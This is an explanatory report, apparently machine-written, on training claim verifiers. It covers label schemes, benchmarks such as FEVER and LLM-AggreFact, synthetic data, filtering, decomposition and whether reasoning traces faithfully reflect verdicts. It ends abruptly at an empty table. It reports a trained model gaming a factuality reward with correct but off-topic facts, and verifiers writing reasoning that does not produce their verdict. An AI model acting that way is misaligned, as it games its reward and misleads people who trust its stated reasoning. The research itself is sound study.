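# Training Language Models to Verify Claims Against a Given Text

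## What a claim verifier does and why it is asked to reason

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether a given text (the passage) supports a given statement (the claim). A claim verifier is a model that does this and returns a verdict such as "supported" or "refuted". Most verifiers today are language models, which learn from large collections of text to produce text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Since 2025 a growing number of research groups have trained them to write out their reasoning before giving the verdict. The verdict alone cannot show whether the written reasoning is a true account of how the model reached that verdict or only plausible text placed before it.

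Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, give a convenient example. The passage is an encyclopedia entry with two relevant facts: George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943, and his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1968. The claim is that Harrison was 25 years old when the album came out. The passage nowhere gives his age, so anyone checking the claim has to work it out from the dates. A verifier could answer in any of these forms:

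| Form of output | What the verifier writes |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | Supported. |
| Verdict, then explanation | Supported. The passage puts Harrison's birth in February 1943 and the album in November 1968, when he was 25. |
| Reasoning trace, then verdict | Harrison's birth date is 25 February 1943. The album dates from November 1968. He turned 25 in February 1968 and would not turn 26 until February 1969. Supported. |

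The explanation and the trace contain much the same information, but the model writes the trace before the verdict and the explanation after it. A language model computes each word from the words before it, so of the two, only the trace can influence the verdict, though it is not guaranteed to.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the two orders predict-then-explain and explain-then-predict. Both appear in *e-SNLI* (2018), a study of textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In its explain-then-predict system, one network wrote an explanation and another chose the label from that explanation alone, so the label had to depend on the explanation. A modern reasoning verifier, by contrast, still has access to the claim and the passage when it writes its verdict.

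### The task in symbols

A verdict-only classifier is a function of a passage *p* and a claim *c*. In the definition that *MiniCheck* (2024) uses for its small fact-checking models,

M(p, c) ∈ {0, 1},

where 1 means that the passage supports the claim and 0 that it does not. The 0 covers both a claim that the passage contradicts and a claim on which it is silent. In practice the model produces a score, and a threshold (usually 0.5) turns the score into a verdict. Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, extend the definition to a verifier that returns a reasoning trace *t* as well as a verdict *v*:

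R(p, c) = (t, v), with v ∈ {0, 1}.

When the model writes the trace first, the probability of the whole output splits into two factors:

P(t, v | p, c) = P(t | p, c) × P(v | p, c, t).

The last factor is conditioned on the passage and the claim as well as the trace. If the verdict would have the same probability whatever the trace contained, the trace has no effect on it, and the model decides directly from *p* and *c*. The formula allows both this case and one in which the verdict depends entirely on the trace.

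In this formulation, the model is given the passage along with the claim. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls this offline verification and contrasts it with online verification, where the model must first search for evidence. The offline setting is less like a fact-checker's work, but it isolates the model's judgement because a failed search cannot cause a wrong verdict.

### Grounded, true and faithful

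A claim is grounded if the passage supports it. Rashkin and colleagues make this precise by asking whether a generic hearer would affirm the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. They deliberately leave out whether the statement is true, and treat the quality of the source as a separate matter.

A claim can easily have one of these properties without the other. Suppose the entry on Harrison misprinted his birth year as 1942. The claim that he was 26 when the album came out would then be grounded but false, and the claim that he was 25 would be true but ungrounded. A verifier that drew on what it had learned elsewhere about the Beatles would get both wrong. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) addresses the same problem with human annotators. Its guidelines discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian" beside a sentence that describes her as a Colombian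 singer. They advise marking the claim "not enough information" rather than refuted, because people can hold two citizenships, and ask annotators to set aside their own knowledge of the world.

Not every training set separates support from accuracy. The instructions for producing data in *HalluGuard* (2025) define a grounded claim as one that is both factually accurate and fully supported by the document. If the document contains an error, these two conditions conflict, and the instructions leave the choice to the labeller.

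"Faithful" causes more trouble because papers apply it to different things. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls a claim faithful to a document if it passes much the same "according to" test, and calls an ungrounded claim a "faithfulness hallucination". *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls the steps of a verifier's reasoning faithful if each inference is sound. In research on whether models' explanations can be trusted, a reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the verdict. This report uses the word in that last sense from here on.

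Faithfulness in this sense is independent of the other properties. A verifier might answer "supported" whenever the claim repeats enough of the passage's words, a shortcut that Rao and colleagues observed in one of their models. Given the Harrison claim, it could write out the date arithmetic correctly and then return the verdict that the shared words had already determined. Its reasoning would be unfaithful even though the claim is grounded, the verdict is correct and every step is sound. Conversely, if a mistake in the subtraction leads the model to the wrong verdict, the trace can be faithful because it shows how the model reached that verdict.

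### What verifiers are for

The most common use of a claim verifier is to check the output of other language models. A system that summarises a report, or that looks up documents and writes an answer from them, can produce sentences that its sources do not support. A verifier compares each sentence with the source. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that break down into 26 to 41 facts. Checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography. Because of this volume, much research goes into small verifiers, even though large general models can do the job.

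Professional fact-checkers are another intended audience, and they want more than a verdict. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten of them on five continents for *Show Me the Work*. They wanted to see which evidence a tool had used, how it got from the evidence to the verdict, and where it was unsure. One compared a tool that only labels items true or false to censorship, and also asked what the difference between confidence scores of 65 and 74 meant. Three others did not know how to interpret such scores either. Ten people are a small sample, but their requests fit a profession that expects readers to be able to retrace its work. Fact-checkers also need to know whether a claim is true, so a verdict on whether one passage supports it is only part of what they need.

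Verifiers also help train other models. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) split a model's long answers into claims, checked each claim against web search results, and used the share of supported claims as part of a reward, a number that training tries to raise. This kind of score can also be used to select training examples. For one of its comparison models, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) took eight responses to each prompt and trained on the one with the highest share of correct claims.

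A verifier's blind spots matter more here because the model being trained will learn to exploit them. Chen and colleagues describe an early run in which the model, asked who Leon Wildes was, replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Judged claim by claim, the answer was excellent, but most of it was not about Wildes, so they had to add a separate reward for relevance.

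### Measuring the verdicts

Plain accuracy is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. On a test set with 800 supported claims and 200 unsupported ones, a verifier that always answers "supported" has an accuracy of 80% without checking any of them. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported ones. This verifier gets 100% on supported claims and 0% on unsupported ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as for a coin toss.

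Some papers, including the one by Seo and colleagues, report macro-F1 instead. The F1 score for a label combines precision (the share of claims given that label that deserve it) with recall (the share of claims deserving the label that get it), and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all labels. The verifier that always answers "supported" has an F1 of 0.89 on supported claims and 0 on unsupported ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.44, or 44 out of 100. The same useless verifier scores 50 on the other measure, so figures from the two measures are not directly comparable.

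### Two reasons to ask for reasoning

One reason to ask a verifier to reason is to improve its accuracy on claims that take several steps to check. In an example from *MiniCheck*, a sentence in an interview summary says that some airlines argue that weather and labour problems are beyond their control, but that experts disagree. The sentence contains four facts. The expert in the interview disputes the airlines' excuse about labour but accepts the one about weather, so one fact is unsupported, which makes the whole sentence unsupported. A classifier that outputs only a verdict has to complete all of these checks before that output, whereas a model that writes a reasoning trace can do them one at a time and use earlier results in later steps.

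There is evidence that written reasoning helps, but only under some conditions. Rao and colleagues trained a small model of one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on the same data with and without written reasoning. Balanced accuracy was 78.1% with it and 57.5% without. Yet the seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck scored 77.4% on the same test without writing any reasoning, so a model can reach that level without it. When Rao and colleagues prompted the original small model to think step by step, with no further training, its score fell from 55.7% to 51.4%. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) tested whether larger models do better when they give the label first or last. The order made a significant difference for GPT-4 on three datasets, where giving the label first was mostly better, but it made no significant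 difference for Gemini 1.5.

The other reason is that people can inspect a trace. A reader who sees the two dates and the subtraction can check them in seconds. However, *STRIVE* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a verifier's accuracy gives little evidence that its reasoning is sound. Faulty reasoning often reaches the right verdict when there are only two options, whereas in mathematics it seldom reaches the right number. A verifier can therefore score well while its traces confuse pieces of evidence or skip half the claim.

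Even a sound reasoning trace may not have affected the verdict. The fact-checkers whom Warren and colleagues interviewed admitted that their own published explanations are tidier than the research behind them. A tidy account is enough for checking one claim, but it is a poor guide to when the checker will go wrong, because it may leave out the habits that cause the errors. Warren and colleagues also cite an experiment in which other kinds of explanation, such as highlighted features and similar examples, made lay readers rely more on a system when it was mistaken.

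Each reason therefore needs its own evidence. Comparing verdicts given with and without a trace gives evidence about accuracy. To learn whether the trace is a true account of how the model reached its verdict, researchers have to change the trace, for instance by altering a step, and see whether the verdict changes to match.

### How training shapes the output

Three training methods recur in this work. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example inputs and outputs to make it more likely to produce those outputs. For a reasoning verifier, each example output is a reasoning trace that ends in a verdict, and a stronger "teacher" model often writes it.

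Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains a model on pairs of outputs to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It makes the preferred output more probable relative to the rejected one, and gives most weight to pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several outputs for the same prompt, and each output receives a reward. Training then makes outputs that score above the group's average more probable and those that score below it less probable.

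Suppose a model trained with GRPO generates eight outputs for the Harrison claim, and a correct verdict earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If six are correct, the average reward is 0.75. All six exceed it by the same amount, so training reinforces them equally, whether they subtracted the dates or merely matched the album's title. In the simplest version of GRPO, every word within an output is also reinforced equally. SFT and DPO also adjust the probability of texts. None of the three methods, in its basic form, compares the trace with the computation that led to the verdict.

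### From FEVER to reasoning verifiers

Large-scale work on the task began in 2018 with FEVER, for which Thorne and colleagues collected 185,445 claims made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Their first system, which had to find its own evidence, gave the right label with the right evidence for only 31.87% of test claims. Meanwhile, research on textual entailment had produced models that judge whether one short text follows from another. *SummaC* (2021) applied such models to summaries, with a best balanced accuracy of 74.4% across six datasets. In 2024, *MiniCheck* introduced small classifiers that matched GPT-4 at one four-hundredth of the cost. Several verifiers trained to reason before giving a verdict appeared in 2025. *STRIVE*, in February, divided its reasoning traces into sub-claims. *HalluGuard* and *Veri-R1* followed in October, and *FaithLens*, which combined SFT with GRPO,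 in December. The 2026 systems give the trace more structure. In *DecomposeRL*, the model writes questions about the claim and answers them from the passage before it decides. *From Verdict to Process* uses reinforcement learning to train evidence gathering, reasoning and the verdict as one sequence of actions.

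## Choosing labels and building the training set

When training rewards correct verdicts, the labels determine which verdicts count as correct. The choice of examples also matters, because a verifier that only matches words between the claim and the text, or guesses from the claim alone, will keep doing so unless the training set contains enough claims for which that method gives the wrong verdict.

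### Two labels or three

FEVER has three labels. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to mark a claim as "supported" if the sentences they had selected from Wikipedia gave strong reason to believe it, "refuted" if those sentences gave strong reason to disbelieve it, and "not enough information" if nothing in Wikipedia could settle it. Many later training sets have only two labels. *MiniCheck* merges "refuted" and "not enough information" because contradictions are rare in its benchmark. A system that only has to delete unsupported sentences from a summary doesn't need the distinction, since it would delete a sentence with either label.

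In other cases, merging "refuted" with "not enough information" can hide a real difference, as an example from *HalluGuard* shows. The passage reports that Apple shares hit record highs after strong international sales took the company past Wall Street's forecasts. The claim is that demand for the iPhone X in emerging markets partly drove the record. The passage doesn't mention the phone or emerging markets, and nothing in it counts against the claim. Under a three-label scheme, the claim would be labelled "not enough information". *HalluGuard* labels it "hallucinated", the same label it would give a claim that the shares had fallen. *DecomposeRL* follows *MiniCheck* in converting its source data to two labels, "supported" and "refuted". That conversion would label the iPhone claim "refuted", even though the passage doesn't contradict it.

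The difference matters because a reader would correct a contradicted claim but look for another source for an unaddressed one. It also affects the trace, because in DecomposeRL the model may answer one of its own sub-questions with "I don't know" but can't give that answer as its verdict. The model can therefore correctly note in its trace that the passage doesn't address the claim and still have to answer "refuted".

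Merging the labels also makes a correct verdict weaker evidence that the reasoning was sound. Suppose the model misreads the Apple passage and concludes that it contradicts the claim. This verdict would count as wrong with three labels, but with two it counts as correct, so training reinforces the misreading.

The merged label's meaning varies by source because each source has a different mix of refuted claims and claims that lack enough information. *SYNTHVERIFY* (Zhao and Flanigan, 2025) lists the label shares of eight benchmarks. In SciFact, a set of scientific claims, 22% are refuted and 35% lack enough information, so the latter make up about three-fifths of the merged class. In PubHealth, a set of public-health claims, the shares are 36% and 4%, so claims that lack enough information make up only a tenth. DecomposeRL draws on both datasets. A model trained on this mixture could learn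 to apply "refuted" differently to a scientific abstract and a news article.

Training with three labels requires passages for "not enough information" claims, but FEVER's annotators recorded evidence only for supported and refuted claims. To fill the gap, Thorne and colleagues tried using either a random sentence from Wikipedia or a sentence from the page that best matches the claim. A random sentence is usually about something else, so a model can identify the label from the mismatch in topic. A sentence from the matching page is closer to the Apple case, where the passage is on the right subject but doesn't settle the claim.

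### What the benchmarks test

Annotators wrote FEVER's claims for the dataset, starting from sentences in the introductions of popular Wikipedia pages. They wrote claims that each contained a single piece of information, then altered them by paraphrasing or negating them, swapping a name or relation for another, or making them more general or more specific. In trials, most annotators had trouble negating a claim except by adding "not". Thorne and colleagues redesigned the interface to discourage this, because a verifier could otherwise learn to answer "refuted" whenever a claim contained "not".

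Most FEVER claims need little reasoning. Only 16.82% require combining evidence from several sentences, and 12.15% require evidence from several pages. For example, verifying the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA requires one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's population rank.

HoVer, a dataset of claims like this, builds on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles to answer. Researchers call each step from one fact to the next a hop. FEVEROUS extends FEVER from running text to structured information such as tables. VitaminC pairs a claim with two almost identical passages, only one of which supports it, so a model that ignores the passage must get one of the two wrong.

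Other benchmarks start from claims that somebody had a reason to make. SciFact pairs about 1,400 expert-written claims with research abstracts and marks the sentences that justify each label. AVeriTeC pairs real-world claims with evidence from the web, which brings it closer to a fact-checker's work. WiCE checks sentences from Wikipedia against the sources they cite.

The usual benchmark for verifiers that check the output of language models is LLM-AggreFact, which *MiniCheck* assembled from ten existing datasets. Later versions add an eleventh, RAGTruth, which consists of answers that models wrote from retrieved passages. The collection covers summaries of news and dialogue, answers to search queries and answers to experts' questions. Only WiCE has human-written claims. In the other datasets, language models wrote the claims, people labelled them, and nobody inserted errors on purpose. This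 makes LLM-AggreFact a better test of practical use than FEVER, but many of its claims take only one or two facts to check. CoverBench adds more complex claims, which Seo and colleagues describe as coming from nine datasets and including some that a verifier must check against financial tables or data files.

### Generating claims to order

Labelling real errors by hand is slow, and most datasets of them are meant for testing only. *MiniCheck* therefore used GPT-4 to write training examples in which the verdict depends on several facts at once. One of its two methods starts from a human-written claim:

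1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts, small statements that a verifier can check one by one.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a passage that mentions all these sentences but does not state the conclusions. This passage supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another passage with one sentence left out, so that one fact has lost half its support. If GPT-4 then confirms that the remaining information does not establish the fact, the new passage counts as not supporting the claim.
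5. Every non-empty subset of the facts becomes a claim of its own. The new passage fails to support it if it includes the weakened fact, and supports it otherwise.

Suppose the claim is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out and that the album was a film soundtrack. Verifying his age requires both his birth date and the release date. Without the sentence that gives his birth date, the passage no longer supports his age or the whole claim, but it still supports the shorter claim that the album was a soundtrack. A claim with *l* facts yields 2^*l* − 1 claims that each use one or more of those facts, or three in this case. The same claim appears with passages that support it and passages that do not, and the same passage appears with claims of both kinds, so neither the claim nor the passage alone is enough to determine the label.

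The other method starts from a human-written document, which makes the passages more realistic. GPT-4 summarises each third of the document in one sentence. The method then deletes the sentences in that third one at a time and checks whether the remaining text still implies each fact in the summary. It also pairs each summary sentence with the other two thirds, which may support parts of it indirectly. These labels depend on a model's judgement, whereas labels in the claim-first method follow largely from how the passage was constructed.

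The two synthetic methods produced 14,000 examples. MiniCheck added 21,000 from ANLI, an entailment dataset, selecting examples that earlier entailment models had got wrong. Both synthetic methods make claims unsupported mainly by removing text, so most of their unsupported claims lack evidence in the remaining text, while the claims that the text contradicts come largely from ANLI.

*HalluGuard* prompts a model directly for claims that contradict a text. It filtered 250,000 web pages for safety, quality and repetition, which left 86,024. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote each page in one of 18 styles, such as a news article, a letter or a dialogue, and then wrote one claim about it. For half the documents, the model was instructed to write a claim that the text explicitly supports. For a quarter, it was instructed to write one that contradicts the text, and for the remaining quarter, a plausible one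 that nobody could check without outside knowledge. *HalluGuard* gave the contradicting and the uncheckable claims the same label.

The prompt for contradictions also requires the error to be recognisable "upon a quick read". In the Apple example, the contradicting claim says that the shares fell sharply and the company's value dropped below $600 billion, which a verifier can reject with little reasoning. The teacher model, Qwen3-32B, agreed with the intended label on 83,020 of the 86,024 claims (96.5%), which suggests that most of the set is easy. Its balanced accuracy is only 77.6% on LLM-AggreFact, where the errors are real. Wrong human labels may explain part of the gap but are unlikely to explain all of it.

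HalluGuard discards the 3,004 claims on which the teacher and the label disagree. For each remaining claim, it pairs the teacher's output with one from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, and marks the teacher's as preferred for preference training. Two judge models then compare the outputs for correct classification, coherent reasoning and clear justification, and HalluGuard keeps only the 75,360 pairs for which both judges chose the teacher's output. This filter raised the finished verifier's average on LLM-AggreFact from 75.3% to 75.7%. The judges don't assess whether the reasoning led to the verdict, so the preferred traces are better argued but don't necessarily show more faithfully how the model reached its verdict.

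Zhao and Flanigan's method needs no source documents. GPT-4o-mini lists subject areas and explains why claims in each are hard to verify. For each area, it drafts a plan, expands the plan into a passage, and picks out three aspects of the passage, such as its figures or the reliability of its sources. It writes a supported claim about each aspect. It then changes a name, date, relation or other detail in the claim to produce a refuted version, and replaces exact details with vaguer wording to produce a "not enough information" version.

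Making a claim vaguer is a doubtful way to get that label. In the prompt's example, "a 70% reduction" in hospitalisation rates becomes "a significant reduction". A passage that reports the 70% reduction also supports the vaguer claim, so the label is wrong. When three researchers labelled 50 of the generated examples, the intended label matched their majority verdict 79.6% of the time. That figure covers all three labels, so it does not measure how many of the errors come from vague claims.

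Even so, training on the data raised InternLM2.5-7B's average balanced accuracy across eight benchmarks from 49.6% to 62.8%. Some of this kind of gain may come from models learning to use all the labels. Before training, Llama-3-8B scored 33.3% on FEVER and 50.0% on FoolMeTwice, which has two labels. A model that always gives the same verdict would get exactly these scores. The staged procedure also helped. On VitaminC, training on 5,000 examples from it gave a balanced accuracy of 56.0%, compared with 38.0% for 30,000 examples that GPT-4o-mini wrote from a single simple prompt.

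### Filtering 155,506 claims down to 5,464

*DecomposeRL*, from May 2026, takes the opposite route and discards most of the existing data. Its reinforcement learning is expensive, because the model writes eight outputs per claim and a judge model scores several properties of each. The final set is less than a quarter the size of the 24,100 examples behind ThinknCheck. It starts from 14 public datasets and shrinks as follows:

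| Stage | What stays | Claims left |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Everything from the 14 datasets | 155,506 |
| Length, overlap and entities | At least three evidence passages, 200 to 10,000 tokens, limited word overlap, at least two named entities | about 76,000 |
| Difficulty | MiniCheck's confidence in the label between 0.3 and 0.8 | 24,355 |
| Duplicates, test overlap and sub-questions | No near-copies, no matches with test claims, at least two sub-questions | 17,328 |
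| Selection | Equal labels, varied claims | 5,000 |
| Long passages | 464 added claims with passages of 3,000 tokens or more | 5,464 |

(A token is a word or piece of a word. The paper's text gives 52,000 as the number left after the difficulty stage, but its counts for the separate datasets add up to 24,355, and 52,000 fits the number removed.)

**Length, overlap and entities.** The limits on length and on the number of passages favour sources with plenty of evidence. The entity rule removes only 0.8% of claims, mainly statements too bare to check, though it can also remove general claims that name nobody. The overlap rule is meant to remove claims that merely repeat the passage, which a verifier can approve by matching words. But a claim that copies a sentence and changes one date also overlaps heavily with the passage, and word-matching fails on such claims. If the rule removes both kinds,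 the training set has fewer examples that reward word-matching and also fewer that penalise it.

**Difficulty.** MiniCheck's seven-billion-parameter version estimates the probability *m* that the passage supports the claim. The filter converts this into confidence in the label:

q = m if the label is "supported", and q = 1 − m if it is "refuted".

A claim is kept if 0.3 ≤ *q* ≤ 0.8. A supported claim with *m* = 0.95 has *q* = 0.95 and is removed because it is too easy. A refuted claim with *m* = 0.95 has *q* = 0.05 and is removed because its label looks wrong. A refuted claim with *m* = 0.6 has *q* = 0.4 and is kept, even though MiniCheck favors the opposite label.

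The filter's weakness is that a low *q* can mean either a bad label or a confident mistake by MiniCheck. Seo and colleagues found that MiniCheck's macro-F1 was about 60 on CoverBench but over 80 on the sources in LLM-AggreFact. Its confident mistakes are therefore likely to be more common on claims that need several steps, which are the claims DecomposeRL is meant for. The filter also changes the balance between sources. Only 3% of FEVEROUS claims (818 of 26,928) pass the first two filters, compared with 27% of PubHealth claims.

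**Duplicates and test overlap.** The filter removes a claim if its text is too similar to an earlier claim's. It uses two measures of similarity, each with a threshold of 0.7. The first is Jaccard similarity, the number of elements two texts share divided by the number that occur in either, which the filter estimates with a fast method called MinHash. The second is the cosine similarity of the texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.

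This can remove one claim from an instructive pair. "George Harrison was 25 years old when Wonderwall Music came out" and the same sentence with "26" share 10 of their 12 distinct words, a Jaccard similarity of 0.83 counting single words. One claim is supported and the other refuted, but only the earlier one would stay. MiniCheck's synthetic data deliberately includes many such pairs, because they force a model to use the detail that decides the verdict.

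For overlap with test claims, the embedding threshold is a looser 0.9, so moderately close paraphrases of test claims can remain in the training set. A larger concern is that the paper treats LLM-AggreFact as an out-of-domain test that contributes nothing to training, but the counts by source include 1,069 training claims from it, more than from any other dataset. Even if none of them matches a test claim, the model has trained on the same kinds of text, so its LLM-AggreFact score is not a clean measure of how well it handles unfamiliar material.

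GPT-5-mini writes sub-questions for each claim, and the training set keeps only claims that need at least two. The final average is 2.63 sub-questions per claim. The set therefore has no claims that one question would settle, so a model trained on it may learn to split simple claims unnecessarily. The number of sub-questions also depends on the model that writes them, and another model might have written three where GPT-5-mini wrote one.

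**Selection.** Half of the 5,000 claims are supported and half refuted, which removes any advantage from always giving the same verdict. In practice most sentences that a language model writes are supported, so a verifier trained on equal shares may raise too many alarms. Each source gets a share proportional to the square root of its size, so that a source with 100 times as many claims gets only ten times as many places. Within each group, the procedure looks for a set *S* that maximises

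f(S) = Σᵢ maxⱼ ⟨cᵢ, cⱼ⟩, with i running over all claims in the group and j over those in S.

Here cᵢ is the embedding of claim *i*, and the angle brackets denote similarity. Each claim in the group contributes its similarity to the nearest selected claim, so the sum is high when every claim has a close representative in *S*. Selecting an isolated claim adds little to the sum beyond that claim's own term. This keeps unusual claims from displacing ordinary ones, but it may also leave out rare kinds of reasoning, and embeddings capture a claim's topic better than the steps needed to check it. With one training run per method, replacing the selected claims with a random sample of the same size lowered the in-domain average by 1.5 points and the CoverBench score by 4.3, but raised the LLM-AggreFact score by 0.4.

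**Long passages.** The median passage for the 5,000 selected claims is only about 500 tokens long, so DecomposeRL adds every remaining claim with a passage of at least 3,000 tokens. This step does not preserve the equal split between labels. In the final set, 51.2% of claims are supported, which implies that about 64% of the added claims are. A model could learn to slightly favor "supported" when the passage is long.

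### Wrong and ambiguous labels

All of these filters assume that most labels are right. Seo and colleagues tested this on 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, after removing statements that nobody could verify as written, such as "This is not considered overpopulation". Checking every example by hand would have taken too long, so they used models to find the suspicious ones.

Four large models gave a verdict and a rationale for each example. In about 40% of cases, at least one of them disagreed with the human label. GPT-4o-mini, with three prompts, then judged whether the dissenting rationale covered the whole claim, supported its own verdict and drew sound inferences. In 344 examples, the rationale passed all three checks. Two of the paper's authors examined each of these, at about four minutes per example, and reviewed many of their disagreements in a second round. They found 117 wrong labels,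 159 ambiguous examples and 68 cases where the model had made a mistake. Of all 1,749 examples, 6.7% had wrong labels and 9.1% were ambiguous. Seo and colleagues warn against applying these rates to the full benchmarks, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the sample.

The most common source of ambiguity was context, for instance when a passage gives only part of a name. In one example, the right label depends on whether the reader knows that "Red Devils" and "United" both refer to Manchester United. FEVER had reported the same problem with the claim "David Beckham was with United". Its annotators could easily take "United" to mean Manchester United because they knew which page the claim came from, but a verifier that sees only the claim and a sentence does not have that information.

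Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples and ranked nine models again:

| Model | Macro-F1 before | Macro-F1 after | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1 | 1 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4 | 3 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5 | 4 |

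The other four models kept their ranks. MiniCheck, the only small specialised verifier of the nine, outputs only a verdict. It fell behind three models that reason before they answer, though it had beaten them on the original labels.

Some of this shift may come from how the errors were found. Human annotators reviewed an example only if a large model disagreed with its label, so every correction moved a label towards a large model's verdict. Mistakes that large models share with the original annotators stayed in place. Seo and colleagues left the four models used to find the errors out of the ranking, but o1 and the Llama models are closely related to those four. The human check makes the individual corrections credible, but the sample of corrections may still favour large models over MiniCheck.

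The same figures show why it is risky to drop every training example on which a teacher disagrees with the label. At least one of the four models disagreed with the label on about 700 examples. Dropping them all would have removed the 276 found to be wrong or ambiguous, but also some 420 others. Of those others, the annotators confirmed 68 as model errors, and the judge had found fault with the model's rationale in the rest. A single teacher would disagree with fewer labels than four models combined, but filtering on its disagreements would still discard sound labels wherever the teacher is wrong.

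Teachers make more mistakes on hard claims, so dropping every claim where the teacher disagrees with the label removes a larger share of the hard claims than of the easy ones. Suppose a training set has 800 easy claims and 200 hard ones, all correctly labelled, and the teacher is right on 95% of the easy claims and 60% of the hard ones. Filtering would remove 40 easy claims and 80 hard ones, reducing the share of hard claims in the set from 20% to under 14%.

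Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct label either, because the teacher can repeat an annotator's mistake, which leaves the wrong label in the set. On some of the 120 hard claims that remain in this example, the teacher will have reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning. If its traces are used as training examples, they will include that reasoning.

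## Splitting a claim into parts that can be checked

A verifier that judges a long claim in one step can overlook part of it. Decomposition turns the claim into sub-claims, or into questions about them, so that the model must address each part in writing. Each part still has to be a statement that a passage can support. He et al. show one of their models reducing a claim about Olympic medals to keywords such as "first place" and "awarding criteria", but a passage can contain all of these words without supporting the claim. Another of their models split the same claim into two sentences that a verifier can check separately, one stating that Olympic medals go to successful competitors at the Games and the other stating what the medal for first place rewards.

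### Three layouts for the trace

Gong and colleagues give every sub-claim its own labelled block. One of their claims is that the defending champion in the men's singles at the 2013 badminton world championships is Chinese and originally from the Wuhan region. Evidence item E1 describes Lin Dan as a Chinese badminton player, and E2 names Lin Dan as the defending champion. The trace has two blocks, C1 and C2:

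| Label | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-claim | The titleholder is Chinese. | The titleholder comes from the Wuhan area. |
| Entity resolution | The titleholder is Lin Dan, according to E2. | The titleholder is Lin Dan, as C1 established. |
| Resolution verification | E2 confirms that Lin Dan was the defending champion in the men's singles. | Left out, because C1 has already checked it |
| Verification | E2 confirms the title and E1 the nationality. | No evidence places Lin Dan in the Wuhan region. |
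| Status | Supported | Refuted |

The resolution gets its own check because a model can easily match a description to the wrong person. If the claim were about the doubles, the model might still link "defending champion" to Lin Dan, the only champion in the evidence. Comparing the whole description with E2 should show that E2 is about the singles.

In STRIVE, a fixed rule derives the verdict from the statuses, so the verdict always follows from something in the trace. The statuses themselves are not guaranteed to, because a model could reach "refuted" from the claim and the evidence alone and then write the rest of the block to match.

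Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies*, borrow their layout from the way people answer true-or-false questions in reading tests. One model splits the claim into atomic facts. Another, which they also train in a smaller version, checks each fact against four criteria in a fixed order:

1. The passage mentions the subject and the object of the fact.
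2. The passage explicitly supports the way the fact describes them.
3. The passage explicitly supports the relation between them.
4. Anything still unverified can be inferred from the passage.

Their example passage says that ice can change into liquid water, that water can change into vapour, "and vice versa". The claim is "Vapour can change into ice." The passage mentions both vapour and ice, and the claim adds no description of either, so it passes the first two criteria. The third criterion checks for an explicit statement that vapour turns into ice, and the passage has none. A stricter method would reject the claim here, but this one leaves the decision to the fourth criterion. "Vice versa" means that vapour can become water and water can become ice, which together support the claim.

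Prompting large models with these criteria cut the length of their output by over 80% compared with unguided reasoning, and Ye and colleagues report accuracy competitive with methods that use more compute. The vapour example is a weak test of whether the model uses the passage, because most language models have already learned elsewhere that vapour can become ice and could write the same four steps from that knowledge.

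*DecomposeRL* replaces the statements with questions. The model first writes a paragraph that breaks the claim down and notes ambiguous terms. It then goes through at least two cycles. In each, it writes a question about one sub-claim, answers it using only the passage, and adds some brief reasoning. The model determines when to stop and give its verdict. For a claim that credits George Orwell with a Nobel Prize, it answers three questions and reaches the verdict "refuted", since Orwell never received one.

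A question in this format should ask about one thing, have a yes-or-no or specific factual answer, and name the people or things in the claim. If the passage doesn't contain the answer, the model may write "I don't know". In one of the paper's traces, the first answer is enough to refute the claim, so the second answer, "I don't know", doesn't affect the verdict. When no other answer determines the verdict, the model has no fixed rule for choosing between its two possible verdicts. Its verdict can therefore contradict its answers, whereas a verdict in STRIVE cannot contradict the statuses.

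### When one refuted part refutes the claim

The usual rule is that a claim is supported only if every part is supported, so one refuted part refutes the whole claim. This matches the meaning of statements joined by "and". However, mistakenly judging one supported part as refuted is enough to mislabel a supported claim as refuted.

Suppose a claim has *n* parts and the verifier judges each one correctly with probability *a*, independently of the others. A supported claim passes only if all *n* judgements are right, which has probability aⁿ. A claim with exactly one false part escapes only if the verifier wrongly accepts that part and rightly accepts all the others, so the verifier catches it with probability

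1 − (1 − a) × aⁿ⁻¹.

| Number of parts | Supported claim passes (a = 95%) | One false part caught (a = 95%) | Supported claim passes (a = 90%) | One false part caught (a = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
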